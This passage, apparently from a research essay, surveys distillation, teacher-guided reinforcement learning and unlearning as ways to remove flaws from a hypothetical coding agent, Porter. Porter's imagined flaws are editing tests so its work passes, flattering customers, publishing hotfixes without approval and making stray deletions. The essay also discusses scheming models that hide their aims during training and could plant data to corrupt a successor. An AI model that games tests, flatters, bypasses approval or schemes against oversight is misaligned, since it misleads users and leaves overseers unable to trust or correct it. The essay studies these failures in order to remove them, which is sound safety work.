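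On-policy distillation can also create flaws that the teacher doesn't have. In another of Cui and colleagues' pairings, 99.4% of the student's answers ran to the length limit and 38% were severely repetitive. The teacher reached its own limit in only 2.1% of answers, and none were severely repetitive, but it gave high probabilities to repetitive text once the student had written it. Training only on answers that ended before the limit reduced the problem. Wang and colleagues describe a related flaw in losses that average scores over tokens, which a student can exploit by padding a wrong answer to dilute a low score or by stopping after a safe opening sentence.

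The choice of tasks can also matter. In *Correcting or Continuing?*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a capable student only on problems it usually got wrong. Accuracy fell in all eight configurations they counted, even as the student's KL divergence from the teacher kept shrinking. They suggest that once the student has made an error, the teacher only continues from it. The main test had 30 problems, so the direction of the result is more trustworthy than its size.

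Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling the Shape of Uncertainty*, seem to disagree. Their students improved about as much on problems the teachers could not solve as on problems they could. The choice of teacher may explain the disagreement. The gains here came from teachers that had additional reinforcement learning, while same-recipe teachers, like the one used in *Correcting or Continuing?*, added little or nothing. In part, these students learned from their teachers where to keep several lines of reasoning open. Deleting a teacher's wrong answers would not necessarily remove the habits behind them.

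Most of these experiments are on mathematics, where a reply is one piece of text. Li and colleagues found that the teacher's scores become less reliable further into a reply, which is a concern for an agent like Porter, whose tasks can run for hours.

### The safety argument

Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote Redwood Research's proposal, worries mainly about flaws worse than Porter's. His central example is a *scheming* model, one that behaves well in training while secretly pursuing aims of its own.

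1. **The student starts clean.** The developers have a capable model that may be seriously misaligned, and a weaker or untrained one that they are confident is not.
2. **Behaviour carries skill.** If the student imitates enough of the old model's work, it will recover most of the old model's abilities.
3. **The developers now have a choice of data.** When they trained the first model, they had to use whatever examples and tasks made it capable. Now that a capable model exists, they can have it work on almost any tasks they like and copy only the runs they approve of.
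4. **The skill does not depend on the cause of the flaw.** Something in the original training produced the bad tendency, but the new training can do without it.
5. **The student can therefore learn the skill without the flaw.**

The argument depends heavily on the third step. Suppose Porter had edited tests in a third of its original training runs. Its developers could not have discarded those runs, because Porter was also learning to program from them. If they had built a detector into the reward, reinforcement learning would have rewarded any test edit that the detector missed. The student's training does not reward it for evading a detector that screens finished runs for distillation, so that detector can be less reliable and still be useful. The developers could also fine-tune Porter until it stopped editing tests on some set of tickets, and then collect its work on those. That fine-tuning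 might leave a deeper problem in Porter's weights, but the student would not start from those weights.

Distilling the results of reinforcement learning takes little compute, so the developers could try several versions of the data and compare the students. The argument applies to dangerous knowledge as well as misbehaviour. Developers could leave such knowledge out of a student, which is the idea behind a method called Unlearn-and-Distill.

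Greenblatt has a more speculative hope for cases in which the copied runs do come from a schemer. A student might learn to predict what a schemer would do without having a schemer's aims, just as an actor can play a murderer without wanting to kill anyone. The student might in effect sample from many possible agents that all fit the training data but would act differently elsewhere. Some of them would have poor strategies, which the developers might catch. An imagined schemer would also lack direct control over the network's internal workings and over how the network responds to further training.

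The developers could then train the student to imitate people or a weaker, trustworthy model, and finish with a small amount of reinforcement learning to elicit its skills. Greenblatt concedes that this last step might bring back the scheming, because the most capable behaviour the student knows how to imitate is the schemer's. The student might also learn to predict the old model so exactly that it reproduces even the old model's rare failures.

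One difficulty is that Greenblatt's proposal and current practice use different data. In the proposal, the student imitates runs that the old model produced, and a developer can inspect those and delete the bad ones. In on-policy distillation, the current practice, the student produces the runs and the teacher scores them, so the flaw is in the scores. Suppose that on hotfix tickets Porter asks for approval 1% of the time and its student asks 60% of the time. If the student asks, it scores ln(0.01/0.60) ≈ −4.1. If it publishes at once, it scores ln(0.99/0.40) ≈ +0.9. Training would teach the student to skip approval even though the data contained no bad runs from Porter.

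The developers could leave out hotfix tickets or have another teacher score them, as Beam's developers assign different teachers to different kinds of task. They could do either only if they knew about the label. Teacher-driven distillation gives them more control over what the student trains on, but the student is worse at recovering from its own mistakes.

### Three ways the argument can fail

Greenblatt calls these techniques mildly to moderately promising, and he lists three ways the student could recover the skills and still end up misaligned.

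The developers may miss subtly bad runs. Porter might weaken a test in a way that looks like ordinary tidying, and no reviewer would object. A scheming model could even plant examples designed to corrupt the student. Greenblatt suggests questioning the student during its training, because at some point it may understand a bad example well enough to explain what is wrong with it but not yet be misaligned enough to lie. Developers could improve their chances by saving the most suspicious runs until late in training. This only helps if bad runs are the sole source of the trouble.

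The student may also **rebuild the same inner structure** from runs that contain nothing bad. Thousands of Porter's reports hold a lot of information about the network that wrote them, and the easiest way for training to reproduce the reports might be to build a similar network with the same hidden tendencies. Filtering out every bad action would not prevent this.

Finally, **distillation may leave the cause in place** if capable systems develop the flaw whatever the examples contain. Greenblatt thinks this case might be basically hopeless, particularly if the result is a single coherent schemer rather than a model that imitates many.

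All three are objections to the claim that the student can avoid inheriting the flaw. Better filtering could fix only the missed runs.

### How closely students match their teachers

The argument also requires the student to recover the skills. *Fidelity* is how closely a student's choices match its teacher's. *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues, 2021) measured it in image classifiers as the share of pictures to which both networks gave the same label. In the simplest tests, the student had the same design as the teacher, so a perfect copy was possible. A small network for recognising handwritten digits reached over 99% agreement with its teacher, but a larger one that sorted photographs into 100 classes stayed below 80%, even with extra training images.

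Training itself turned out to be the main obstacle. In a simplified experiment, the student agreed with its teacher on only 79% of the very images it was trained on. More than sixteen times as much training raised this to just 83%. The researchers then mixed the teacher's final weights with random ones to give the student a head start:

θ_start = λ · θ_teacher + (1 − λ) · θ_random

The student still often disagreed with the teacher when λ was 0.25 or below, but agreement rose to nearly 100% at 0.375 and above. Starting the student from the teacher's initial random weights made no difference.

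A student that starts near the flawed weights can copy the teacher almost perfectly, but it may also copy the flaw that distillation was meant to remove. A student that starts from random weights is likely to copy the teacher less closely. Starting from a pretrained base model may be a good compromise. In Thinking Machines' experiment, the KL divergence between the base-model student and its teacher fell almost to zero. But the company measured this on mathematics, and the match could be much worse on tasks outside the distillation data.

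Later studies also find that students copy their teachers imperfectly. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) reports that fidelity always fell short of 100%, though closer copies benefited more from distillation when data was scarce. In language models, *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found only a weak link between how closely students matched their teachers and how well the students performed. A student can do well on a benchmark and still behave differently from its teacher, for better or worse. In Stanton and colleagues' experiments, students sometimes outscored their teachers because they had not copied them exactly.

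Small mismatches also add up over a long task. If a student made the same choice as Porter at 99.9% of steps, and its mismatches were independent, it would match Porter at every step in only about 37% of 1,000-step tasks. Many of the differences would be harmless, such as a different variable name. *How Is Uncertainty Propagated in Knowledge Distillation?* (2026) accordingly compares complete responses instead of single tokens, and warns that distillation adds systematic distortions however good the teacher is.

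Imperfect copying can lose skills as well as flaws. Suppose Porter can rescue a half-finished database migration, a job that comes up about as rarely as a stray deletion. A student that didn't learn the deletions could easily fail to learn the rescues too. The developers could fix this by giving Porter more broken migrations to repair and adding its work to the data, but only if they knew that Porter had the skill.

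## The case for using the old agent as a temporary guide

A student that only imitates Porter cannot recover a skill it failed to copy, and nothing in its training pushes it to drop a flaw it copied. Training with a reward can correct both problems. Porter's developers could start again from the base model and train it by reinforcement learning on real tickets, with Porter showing at each step what it would have done. This would spare the student most of the early trial and error, and the developers would stop consulting Porter once the student could manage alone.

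This should be faster than a restart, and the student can still outperform its teacher. Experiments support both claims when performance is measured by score. Whether the student also loses Porter's flaws depends almost entirely on the reward.

### Kickstarting

Schmitt, Hudson and colleagues (2018), in *Kickstarting Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave the basic method its name. The student acts, collects rewards and learns from them as usual. In every situation it reaches, the researchers also query the teacher for its action probabilities, and an extra term in the loss penalises the student for differing from them:

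L_kick(θ) = L_RL(θ) + λ_k · E_{s∼π_θ}[ H(π_T, π_θ) ]

H(π_T, π_θ) = −Σ_a π_T(a|s) · ln π_θ(a|s)

L_RL is the ordinary reinforcement-learning loss, H is the cross-entropy between teacher and student, and k counts the training updates. The cross-entropy equals the forward KL plus a term that depends only on the teacher, so the student can lower it only by moving closer to the teacher. While the weight λ_k is high, the student gets a correction at every step, even in tasks where rewards are rare. The weight falls to zero during training, after which the student learns only from the reward.

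The researchers tested this on DMLab-30, a set of thirty tasks in simulated three-dimensional worlds that include mazes, foraging and laser tag. A score of 100 means human level on every task. The teacher was a small network that scored 39.7 after 10 billion frames of play. The student, a new and much deeper network, reached the teacher's score in about 1 billion frames and finished at 56.9. The same network finished at 51.9 without a teacher. With a separate expert teacher for each task, the student finished at 73.8. It reached a score of 50 in 0.85 billion frames, while the same network without a teacher needed 8.14 billion, or 9.58 times as many.

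These results depended heavily on how quickly the teacher's influence faded, as a comparison of schedules with the single small teacher shows.

| Teacher's weight λ | Final score |
|---|---|
| No teacher | 51.9 |
| Constant at 1 | 41.2 |
| From 1 to 0 over 1 billion frames | 59.4 |
| From 1 to 0 over 2 billion frames | 60.8 |
| From 1 to 0 over 4 billion frames | 53.1 |
| From 2 to 0 over 4 billion frames | 50.3 |

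A student under constant guidance learned quickly at first but then plateaued near its teacher's level, more than ten points below what it would have reached without guidance. Even temporary guidance could do slight harm if it was strong and lasted too long.

In their main experiments, Schmitt and colleagues set λ automatically by training a population of students side by side. Periodically, a weak student copied the network weights and settings of a stronger one, with small random changes to the settings. λ became negligible after about 2 billion frames. The same process removed a bad teacher, the expert for one laser-tag task, which had never learned to play. Its weight soon went to zero, while the student mastered the task with help from the expert on an easier version. But because the process selects students by score, it would have kept a teacher that played well and had an unpleasant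 habit.

In one maze task, the agent has to find the same goal repeatedly, each time from a new starting point, so it helps to remember the layout. The network without a teacher never learned to do this. The expert did, and surprisingly so did its student, even though the loss compared only their actions. The student could not predict the expert's moves without a memory of the maze, so it developed one during training. This is good news for developers who want to keep Porter's skills, but it is also a small, concrete case of a student rebuilding part of its teacher's inner workings from behaviour alone, which Redwood Research worries about.

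### Reincarnating reinforcement learning

Agarwal and colleagues wanted a method that would work between agents of different kinds. Their students learned Q-values, estimates of the return from each action, and usually took the action with the highest one. The standard loss for such a student is the temporal-difference error:

L_TD(θ) = E[ ( Q_θ(s,a) − r − γ · max_{a′} Q̄(s′,a′) )² ]

Here r is the reward, s′ is the next situation and Q̄ is a slightly older copy of the student's own estimates. The loss is small when each estimate agrees with the reward that followed plus the estimate for the next step. *QDagger*, the paper's method, adds the teacher's cross-entropy:

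L_QDagger(θ) = L_TD(θ) − λ_t · E_s[ Σ_a π_T(a|s) · ln π_θ(a|s) ]

The student converts its Q-values into probabilities π_θ with the same temperature formula that Rusu and colleagues used for policy distillation. Training has three phases.

1. The student trains with this loss on a log of the teacher's play.
2. The student plays for itself and trains with the same loss on its own games. In the Atari experiments, λ_t was 1 − G/G_T, where G and G_T are the student's and the teacher's average returns, or zero if the student was ahead.
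3. At a fixed point, λ_t drops to zero and the student continues on reward alone.

Kickstarting, in these terms, is QDagger without the first phase.

The Atari test was deliberately hard. The teacher had played 400 million frames of each of ten games. The student got 10 million frames and the last million steps of the teacher's log, and it had to continue without the teacher after 6 million frames. On a scale where the teacher scores 1, an agent trained from scratch for 10 million frames scored about 0.39. QDagger was the only one of six methods to outscore the teacher, which it did in 75% of its runs.

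Some of the competing methods performed well until weaning. DQfD, which learns from demonstrations and penalises the student for preferring any other action, collapsed when the penalty ended. Kickstarting's performance also dropped, severely when the student estimated returns from a single step of play, and never exceeded the teacher's. In Space Invaders, kickstarting finished with about 2,460 points and QDagger with 6,892, compared with the teacher's 7,614. Other methods performed poorly even before weaning. Mixing the teacher's log into the student's practice barely helped, and letting the teacher play the start of each game did not help at all.

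Agarwal and colleagues suspect that the collapse comes from the Q-values. Under both losses, a student's estimates are a compromise between the teacher's preferences and the rewards. When the teacher's term is removed, the estimates no longer fit the remaining loss, and the student's behaviour changes while they adjust. Estimating returns over three steps of play let students recover quickly. Porter's student would be policy-based, so such estimates would not drive its choices, but Porter's developers should still let it train alone for a while before judging it.

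The researchers also tested a version of QDagger with a constant λ. That student surpassed its teacher but soon levelled off, while the student trained with a decreasing λ kept improving, much as in DMLab-30.

### A test that fine-tuning lost and one it won

Two other experiments in the same paper compare a guided student with further training of the old network. In the first, a simulated humanoid with 21 controllable joints had to run. The old agent had almost stopped improving after 10 million steps. Further training brought no lasting gain, and after 15 million steps its performance fell badly at every learning rate the researchers tried. They think long training may have used up the network's capacity to learn. A new agent with a larger network and a different learning algorithm did not have this problem. With the old agent as its guide, it outperformed an unguided copy for the first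 10 million steps. After that the two performed alike, so guidance saved 10 to 12 hours of computing but did not improve the final result.

The second experiment used a simulator of stratospheric balloons. A balloon can only rise, sink or hold its height to catch a helpful wind, and the agent must keep it within 50 km of a ground station. The old agent, Perciatelli, had trained for 40 days in the Loon balloon project's production simulator. Three new agents trained from scratch for half a day failed to match it. With Perciatelli as a guide, one of two new designs matched it and the other beat it, but fine-tuning Perciatelli itself produced the best results.

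Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to Perciatelli's earlier training, which covered a wider region of the world than the students' simulator. The students had little chance to learn from that extra experience because they could query Perciatelli only in the situations they met. So it makes sense to keep the old network if it has learned more than the new training will bring out, and to replace it if it can no longer learn. Porter probably meets the first condition, but keeping its network would also preserve anything else in its weights that the training tickets don't bring out.

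### When to remove the teacher from a language model

Since 2025, most work on this method has moved to language models, and much of it is about when to remove the teacher. Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *RetireOPD*, come closest to Porter's situation. They trained agents to do household tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation. The teacher and student began as the same general-purpose model. The teacher first learned by reinforcement learning with written hints in its prompt. The student, in effect an earlier checkpoint of the teacher, then learned without the hints from both the reward and the reverse KL to the teacher. The researchers removed the teacher when the gap between the two models stopped shrinking and the student succeeded at least 90% as often as the teacher.

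With 3-billion-parameter models, the teacher was removed at step 60, and the student ended with a success rate of 93.8%. The student reached 82.8% when the teacher stayed to the end and 75.0% without a teacher. The teacher's own success rate was 79.7%. Removing the reward and keeping the teacher made the student worse. These differences are large, but the 75.0% is a weak baseline, since another reinforcement-learning method in the same comparison reached 92.2% without a teacher.

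The paper has a simple account of why a teacher stops being useful. Let g be the direction in which to move the weights to raise the expected reward fastest, and h the direction that widens the gap to the teacher fastest. Training moves the weights by a small step η along g − λh, and the expected reward changes by about

η · ( ‖g‖² − λ⟨g, h⟩ )

When raising the reward also brings the student closer to the teacher, ⟨g, h⟩ is negative and the teacher speeds up learning. Once the reward favours actions the teacher would not take, ⟨g, h⟩ turns positive and the teacher slows learning down. The gap between student and teacher changes at the rate ⟨g, h⟩ − λ‖h‖². If the gap has stopped shrinking, either the two signals conflict or the student has little left to learn from the teacher.

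In *RELAY*, Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2026) compared removing the teacher with the alternatives more directly. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model to answer medical questions, with a second model scoring each answer against a list of criteria. The teacher was a frozen copy of the starting model that could see the list. After 200 steps, they split one training run into four. Late in training, the run without a teacher had gained 5.06 points since the split, compared with 2.88 for the run that kept the teacher at full strength, 4.11 for the run with a weakened teacher, and 3.76 for the run that replaced the teacher with a copy of the current student. Each figure comes from a single run, so the order of the two middle results means little.

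By the time the teacher was removed, the student had stopped improving through imitation but still had more to learn. The teacher, which could see the list, scored about 90, while the student scored about 40. Zheng and colleagues also found that applying the teacher's term to about half the text worked better than applying it to all of it. They mainly left out answers that scored below average for their question. On a poor answer, the teacher may only continue from the mistake, as *Correcting or Continuing?* describes.

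In *Sequential Beats Joint*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue for finishing distillation before reinforcement learning begins, rather than fading the teacher out while both run. They distilled an 8-billion-parameter teacher into a 1.7-billion-parameter base model for 60 steps with no reward, then switched to reinforcement learning with no teacher. On three kinds of logic puzzle, this student solved 80.6% on average. A student that learned from both signals at once solved 68.9% when the weight on the teacher's signal fell a hundredfold during training, and 62.8% when the weight stayed constant. The teacher solved 59.9%. On mathematics, all the methods scored similarly, and the two-stage student was statistically tied with the three best alternatives.

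Yu and colleagues also got steadier training and a better final result by removing the teacher suddenly than by fading it out gradually. Schmitt and colleagues got their best students with a gradual fade, but they did not test sudden removal. *GIFT* (2026) instead keeps the teacher's weight constant and applies it to fewer and fewer tokens until none are left. It also cautions that such schedules may differ in how much total teaching the student gets, which makes them hard to compare fairly.

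The reinforcement learning that follows distillation matters more for flaws. In Li, Chen and colleagues' experiments, distillation raised the share of puzzles the student could solve within 32 attempts from 33% to 95%. Reinforcement learning then mostly made the student choose better among things the teacher might have done, and seldom led it to do anything else. If Porter never asks for approval on a hotfix ticket, a student that has copied it closely will almost never ask either. Even if asking were rewarded, the student would rarely earn the reward and so would learn very little from it.

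### What weaning does to a flaw

None of these researchers set out to remove a bad habit, but a small calculation shows what their method would do to one. Take a single situation in which an agent can act well or badly. The teacher acts badly with probability q = 0.3 and the student with probability p. Let d be the reward for the bad action minus the reward for the good one. Leaving out the rest of the kickstarting loss, the student minimises

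L(p) = −d·p − λ·[ q·ln p + (1 − q)·ln(1 − p) ]

The first term is the reward with its sign reversed, and the second is the cross-entropy. At the minimum the slope is zero, which gives

λ(p − q) = d·p(1 − p)

The table shows where p settles as the teacher's weight falls.

| Effect of the flaw on reward | λ = 1 | λ = 0.1 | λ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costs reward (d = −1) | 0.16 | 0.03 | 0.003 |
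| Makes no difference (d = 0) | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Earns reward (d = +1) | 0.55 | 0.93 | 0.99 |

Weaning removes only the flaw that lowers the reward. Where a behaviour doesn't affect the reward, the student copies the teacher's rate exactly, however weak the teacher's influence becomes. Once λ reaches zero, this loss no longer affects p, so p stays at 0.3 unless learning elsewhere in the network shifts it. The full kickstarting loss also includes a small bonus for unpredictable behaviour, which would push p towards 0.5.

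Only the ratio of d to λ matters. A flaw that reduces reward by a tenth as much persists until the teacher's weight is ten times lower. Constant guidance therefore fails even for punished flaws, since some of the flaw remains at any fixed λ above zero. *Beyond the Last Loop* (2026) makes the general point that the best a student can do stays tied to a teacher that never changes. Its remedy is to replace the teacher with a copy of the student whenever the student has caught up. In the example with d = −1 and λ = 1, one replacement would lower p from 0.16 to about 0.09 and a second to about 0.04. With d = 0, p would stay at 0.3 after every replacement.

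The choice of KL makes a difference too. With reverse KL, as in *RetireOPD*, the student settles where

ln( p/(1 − p) ) = ln( q/(1 − q) ) + d/λ

For d = −1, this gives p ≈ 0.14 at λ = 1 and about 0.00002 at λ = 0.1. A punished flaw would then be almost gone before the teacher was removed. The neutral flaw would again stay at 0.3.

The example also reproduces the pattern that Yu and colleagues use to decide when to remove the teacher. Suppose an untrained student starts at p = 0.5 and the reward punishes the flaw. At first, both the reward and the teacher push p down. Once p drops below 0.3, the reward keeps pushing it down but the teacher pulls it back up, so the gap between student and teacher narrows and then widens. If the flaw doesn't affect the reward, the gap closes and stays closed, and the student has copied the flaw by the time a stopping rule removes the teacher.

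Three of Porter's four flaws would survive or get worse under its original reward, which is based on passing tests. Flattery and publishing a hotfix without approval don't affect the tests, so the student would pick up both at about Porter's rate. Editing tests increases reward, but Porter edits only some of the tests it could. Imitating Porter would therefore limit the student's test editing at first, but once weaned, the student would go on to edit more tests than Porter ever did. Stray deletions might reduce reward if they broke something the tests check, but, as in repair in place, they would be too rare for training to correct.

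The developers therefore have to correct the reward first, by protecting the tests and penalizing flattery and unapproved releases. After that, the method looks much like repair in place. The calculation above also applies to Beigi and colleagues' KL penalty, including the remainder that a constant weight leaves behind. Unlike a repaired agent, a guided student eventually trains without the old agent and does not start from its weights.

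Those other weights give the developers another option for neutral flaws. They could switch off Porter's term (d = 0) wherever a known flaw appears, much as they could leave hotfix tickets out of distillation. The student would start with the base model's habits in those places, and nothing would teach it Porter's. This works only if the base model doesn't already have a similar habit. If the developers were repairing the old network instead, the same gap in training would leave the flaw unchanged.

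### Learning from a damaged teacher

Spigler (2024), in *Proximal Policy Distillation*, tested teachers that performed poorly. The method combines PPO, a widely used form of reinforcement learning, with a penalty for diverging from the teacher. The student starts from random weights and chooses its own actions. PPO limits how far each update can move the policy, and Spigler applies a similar limit to the penalty. The penalty's weight, λ, stays constant, so the method does not phase out the teacher.

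Spigler damaged the teachers by adding random noise to their weights, then trained larger students on four Atari games and four Procgen games. A program generates Procgen's levels, so students can play levels they have never seen. Scores are fractions of the intact teacher's score.

| | Atari | Procgen |
|---|---|---|
| Damaged teacher | 0.34 | 0.65 |
| Student, imitation only, on the teacher's games | 0.40 | 0.63 |
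| Student, imitation only, on its own games | 0.46 | 0.64 |
| Student, imitation and reward | 0.64 | 0.71 |

Students that only imitated ended up little better than the damaged teachers. Adding the reward recovered nearly half of the lost score on Atari and about a sixth on Procgen. The Atari estimates are rough, with a 95% interval of 0.48 to 0.80 for the best students. Still, they fit the calculation, which predicts that when the teacher guides the student throughout training, the student corrects some of the errors that reduce reward and keeps the rest. In a separate test with intact teachers, a smaller λ slowed learning slightly and let students outperform their teachers by more.

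Random noise makes an agent clumsy, which lowers its score. The experiment doesn't show what would happen to a flaw that doesn't affect the score, like Porter's flattery, and the other studies here didn't measure one either.

Developers could have the student follow the teacher only where it helps, rather than everywhere at first and nowhere later. *TADPO* (2026), a method for off-road driving, trains the student on the teacher's runs only when their return is higher than the student's expected return from its own driving. This screens out the teacher's poor runs, but a successful run can still contain a bad habit. If Porter repaired the code and then flattered the customer, the run would count as a success.

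*When to Follow the Teacher* (2026) makes the comparison for single actions of a language model. It weights each action the teacher suggests by how much more reward the student could expect from taking it than from following its own choice. This finer comparison might stop the student from copying neutral flaws such as Porter's flattery, which brings no extra reward. For the same reason, the teacher would no longer reinforce Porter's harmless or useful habits, such as explaining its changes clearly. The method would also treat an edit that makes a failing test pass as good advice.

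### Equally good teachers, different students

A better teacher usually produces a better student, but the teacher's score is not the only factor. Agarwal and colleagues trained the same Atari student with two teachers that scored about the same. One had trained from scratch for 400 million frames, and the other was the fine-tuned Nature DQN. The students ended up with different scores. They concluded that the result depends on how the teacher behaves as well as on how well it performs.

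Language models show the same effect. Li and colleagues, who set out the two conditions for successful on-policy distillation, distilled two 4-billion-parameter teachers separately into copies of the same small base model. The teachers had broadly similar scores in mathematics, but one was a general-purpose assistant and the other had gone straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning. The second teacher's preferred next tokens were closer to the student's from the start, and it produced the better student. The assistant's student eventually agreed with its teacher about as closely as the other student did with its own, but it remained less accurate.

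Wang and colleagues compared four teachers of differing ability. Students of the weaker teachers improved quickly at first but soon levelled off. The best student learned from the second-best teacher, a network of its own size, rather than from the best teacher, which was larger.

In all these cases, the researchers measured the score, so the differences they found were in the score. Agarwal and colleagues' warning about inherited "undesirable traits" also covers differences that would not show up there. They did not test for any, but the calculation suggests how much the choice of teacher could matter, because with a neutral reward the student behaves badly as often as the teacher does. Porter's developers probably have dozens of saved checkpoints that could serve as the guide. An earlier one that passes slightly fewer tests but flatters in two reports out of ten instead of nine may well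 be the better teacher, since reward can make up the missing skill after weaning but would not reduce the flattery.

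## What inherited weights carry unseen

A network can behave well after a repair whether the flaw has gone from its weights or is only suppressed. To tell which, researchers use a *relearning test*, in which they briefly train the network on the removed behaviour and measure how fast it returns. If the behaviour is gone from the weights, the network should need about as much training to learn it as one that never had it.

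Most relearning tests come from research on *machine unlearning*, which tries to remove a skill or a body of knowledge from a trained model.

### Two networks that behave alike

In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) gave repair in place the best possible target, an "oracle" model that had never been trained on the skill to be removed. They first trained a language model with 100 million weights on 2 billion tokens, half English and half Korean, and treated Korean as the skill to remove. Its oracle had the same design but saw only the English half. In a second set-up, a 300-million-weight model learned all four arithmetic operations, while its oracle learned only addition and subtraction.

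The researchers then used *oracle matching*, training two students to match the oracle's probabilities on all the data, including the Korean text or the multiplication and division problems. One student started as the fully trained model and the other started from random weights. The forward KL from the oracle fell towards zero for both, so both behaved like a model that had never learned the skill.

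In the relearning test, the researchers trained both students and the oracle on the removed skill for 500 steps, or about 8 million tokens of Korean or 2 million of arithmetic. They tried ten learning rates and used the best result at each point, as anyone trying to recover the skill would. The student that started with the trained model's weights regained the skill quickly, while the one that started with random weights took about as long as the oracle. This difference appeared at every learning rate.

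A real repair has no oracle to copy, so Porter's developers would have worse examples than these and could expect no better result. But the networks were tiny, and half of the training text had been used to teach them Korean, far more than any developer would devote to a habit like flattery.

A likely explanation is that fine-tuning only has to change the model's output. It can leave most of the machinery for Korean alone and alter the last steps that use it. *Erase or Hide?* (2025) found signs of this in models that had unlearned facts by a common method. It tested whether the model's inner layers favoured the right answer or a random wrong one. A model with no trace of the fact would favour the right answer half the time. In some of the later layers, the unlearned model did so only about 20% of the time, which would be hard to explain unless it still represented the right answer.

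### Suppress first, then distil

Lee and colleagues' practical method, *Unlearn-and-Distill*, replaces the oracle with a suppressed copy of the flawed model.

1. Suppress the unwanted skill in the trained model with an ordinary unlearning method.
2. Distil the suppressed model into a randomly initialised network of the same design, using forward KL on unlabelled pretraining text.

The researchers tried three methods for the first step. Gradient difference raises the model's error on unwanted examples and lowers it on wanted ones by minimising −L_forget + L_retain. Maximum entropy trains the model to treat every next token as equally likely on unwanted text. Representation misdirection pushes the model's internal activity in a random direction on unwanted text. These methods needed labels for less than 0.01% of the pretraining data.

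The suppressed models relearned Korean much faster than the students distilled from them, some of which were almost as slow as a model trained from scratch on filtered data. The students' training data included Korean text throughout, but their teachers' predictions for it had become useless, so the students could learn little Korean from them.

Distillation could not fully make up for poor unlearning in the first step. In the arithmetic set-up, the model trained with representation misdirection had 62% accuracy on addition and subtraction and 6.8% on multiplication and division, compared with 80% and 1.3% for the model trained with maximum entropy. The student distilled from the representation misdirection model resisted relearning less well than the other student, though still better than its teacher.

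These results give some support to Redwood Research's suggestion that developers first repair the flawed agent on the distillation tasks and then distil it. Lee and colleagues' student models had to start from random weights because the unwanted skill had come from pretraining. Porter's known flaws appeared during reinforcement learning, so its base model should be clean enough to start from, unless it had already learned to flatter from the pretraining text.

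### Adding noise instead of starting over

Training a network from random weights is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the old network and repairing it by distillation. Their method, UNDO (Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs), takes the suppressed model as the teacher and gives the student the starting weights

θ_start = (1 − α) · θ_suppressed + α · β · N

Here N is a set of random values like those used to initialise a network, α sets how much of the old weights to discard, and β sets the size of the noise. With α = 0 the student starts as an exact copy of the teacher, and with α = β = 1 it starts from random weights. Distillation continues until the student recovers at least 95% of the teacher's performance on the wanted skills or has gone through the pretraining data once.

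To compare settings, the researchers measured performance P on the removed skill after relearning and calculated

robustness = (P_UNDO − P_suppressed) / (P_filtered − P_suppressed)

A score of 0 means the skill returns as easily as in the suppressed model, and 1 means it returns only as easily as in a model trained from scratch on filtered data. For Korean, robustness rose roughly in line with α, and even α = 0.2 helped noticeably. For arithmetic, α had to be at least 0.55 to make a meaningful difference. At its strongest setting, UNDO matched the filtered model's robustness with 60–80% of the computation. The size of the noise mattered much less than α.

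Stanton and colleagues' image classifiers started from nearly the same kind of mixture and copied their teacher almost perfectly when the equivalent α was 0.625 or less. Lee and colleagues used α = 0.6 when they compared UNDO with other methods. There may therefore be a narrow range of α in which a student still copies its teacher faithfully but has lost most of what was hidden in the teacher. The evidence for this is weak, because the two studies used such different networks and tests.

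The results were weaker on a real pretrained model. Lee and colleagues tested UNDO on Gemma-2-2B, using questions about biology and cybersecurity as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. With α = 0.25 and no noise, UNDO made the knowledge harder to relearn in every configuration. But it also lowered the score on MMLU, a broad test of general knowledge, by 4.88% on average, and other methods offered a similar trade-off. With larger α, the model didn't recover. Its MMLU accuracy fell from 0.55 to 0.37 with α = 0.35, and to 0.25 with α = 0.6, which is the score expected from guessing among four options.

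The researchers blame the short distillation. They used 300 million tokens, or 0.015% of Gemma's pretraining data, while their small models had needed 20% to 35% of their own pretraining data at α = 0.6. They expect AI companies to get better results with more data and computation. That is plausible, but 20% of Gemma's pretraining data would be about 400 billion tokens. Porter's developers have a clean base model and would probably be better off distilling into that.

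### From skills to habits

Korean and multiplication are skills, while flattery and making unapproved releases are habits. Redwood Research cites Lee and colleagues' paper as an example of controlling what a model can do, and argues separately about misalignment.

A relearning test is harder to interpret for a habit than for a language. A network needs a lot of text to learn Korean, so slow relearning is good evidence that the Korean has gone. But a capable model could learn to flatter from a handful of examples, whether or not it had ever flattered anyone. As a control, Porter's developers could train the repaired Porter, the distilled student and the untouched base model on the same few flattering reports. Fast learning would be a sign of residue only if the repaired Porter learned clearly faster than the base model.

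Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, looked for such an effect by teaching models a behaviour, weakening it with other fine-tuning and then teaching it again. The models learned it substantially faster the second time in all three settings tested: safety, emergent misalignment and text sentiment. The researchers call this rehearsal priming. The residue is desirable in the safety case, but their theory applies equally to unwanted behaviour, so a repaired flaw should also return faster than it first developed.

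The theory also suggests how to make a repair last longer. Let s be the probability that the model's reply will show the wanted behaviour. For each possible next token i, let w_i be its probability in replies that show the behaviour and u_i its probability in replies that don't. Let π_i be the model's overall probability for the token and p_i its frequency in the new training data. In the simplest version, where learning about one token doesn't spill over to others, a small training step changes s in proportion to

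s(1 − s) · Σ_i (w_i − u_i)(p_i − π_i)

The terms with p_i represent the pull of the new data. The terms with π_i come from the model itself, and Huang and colleagues call their effect the rebound force. After a successful repair, s is close to 1 and π_i is close to w_i. If wanted and unwanted replies use different tokens, the rebound is then about −Σ w_i². If every corrected report from Porter opens with the same word, Σ w_i² is 1. With ten equally common openings it is 0.1, so the pull back towards flattery is ten times weaker. The researchers' experiments with more and less varied safety data fit this prediction. Porter's developers should therefore vary their corrected reports rather than replace one stock opening with another.

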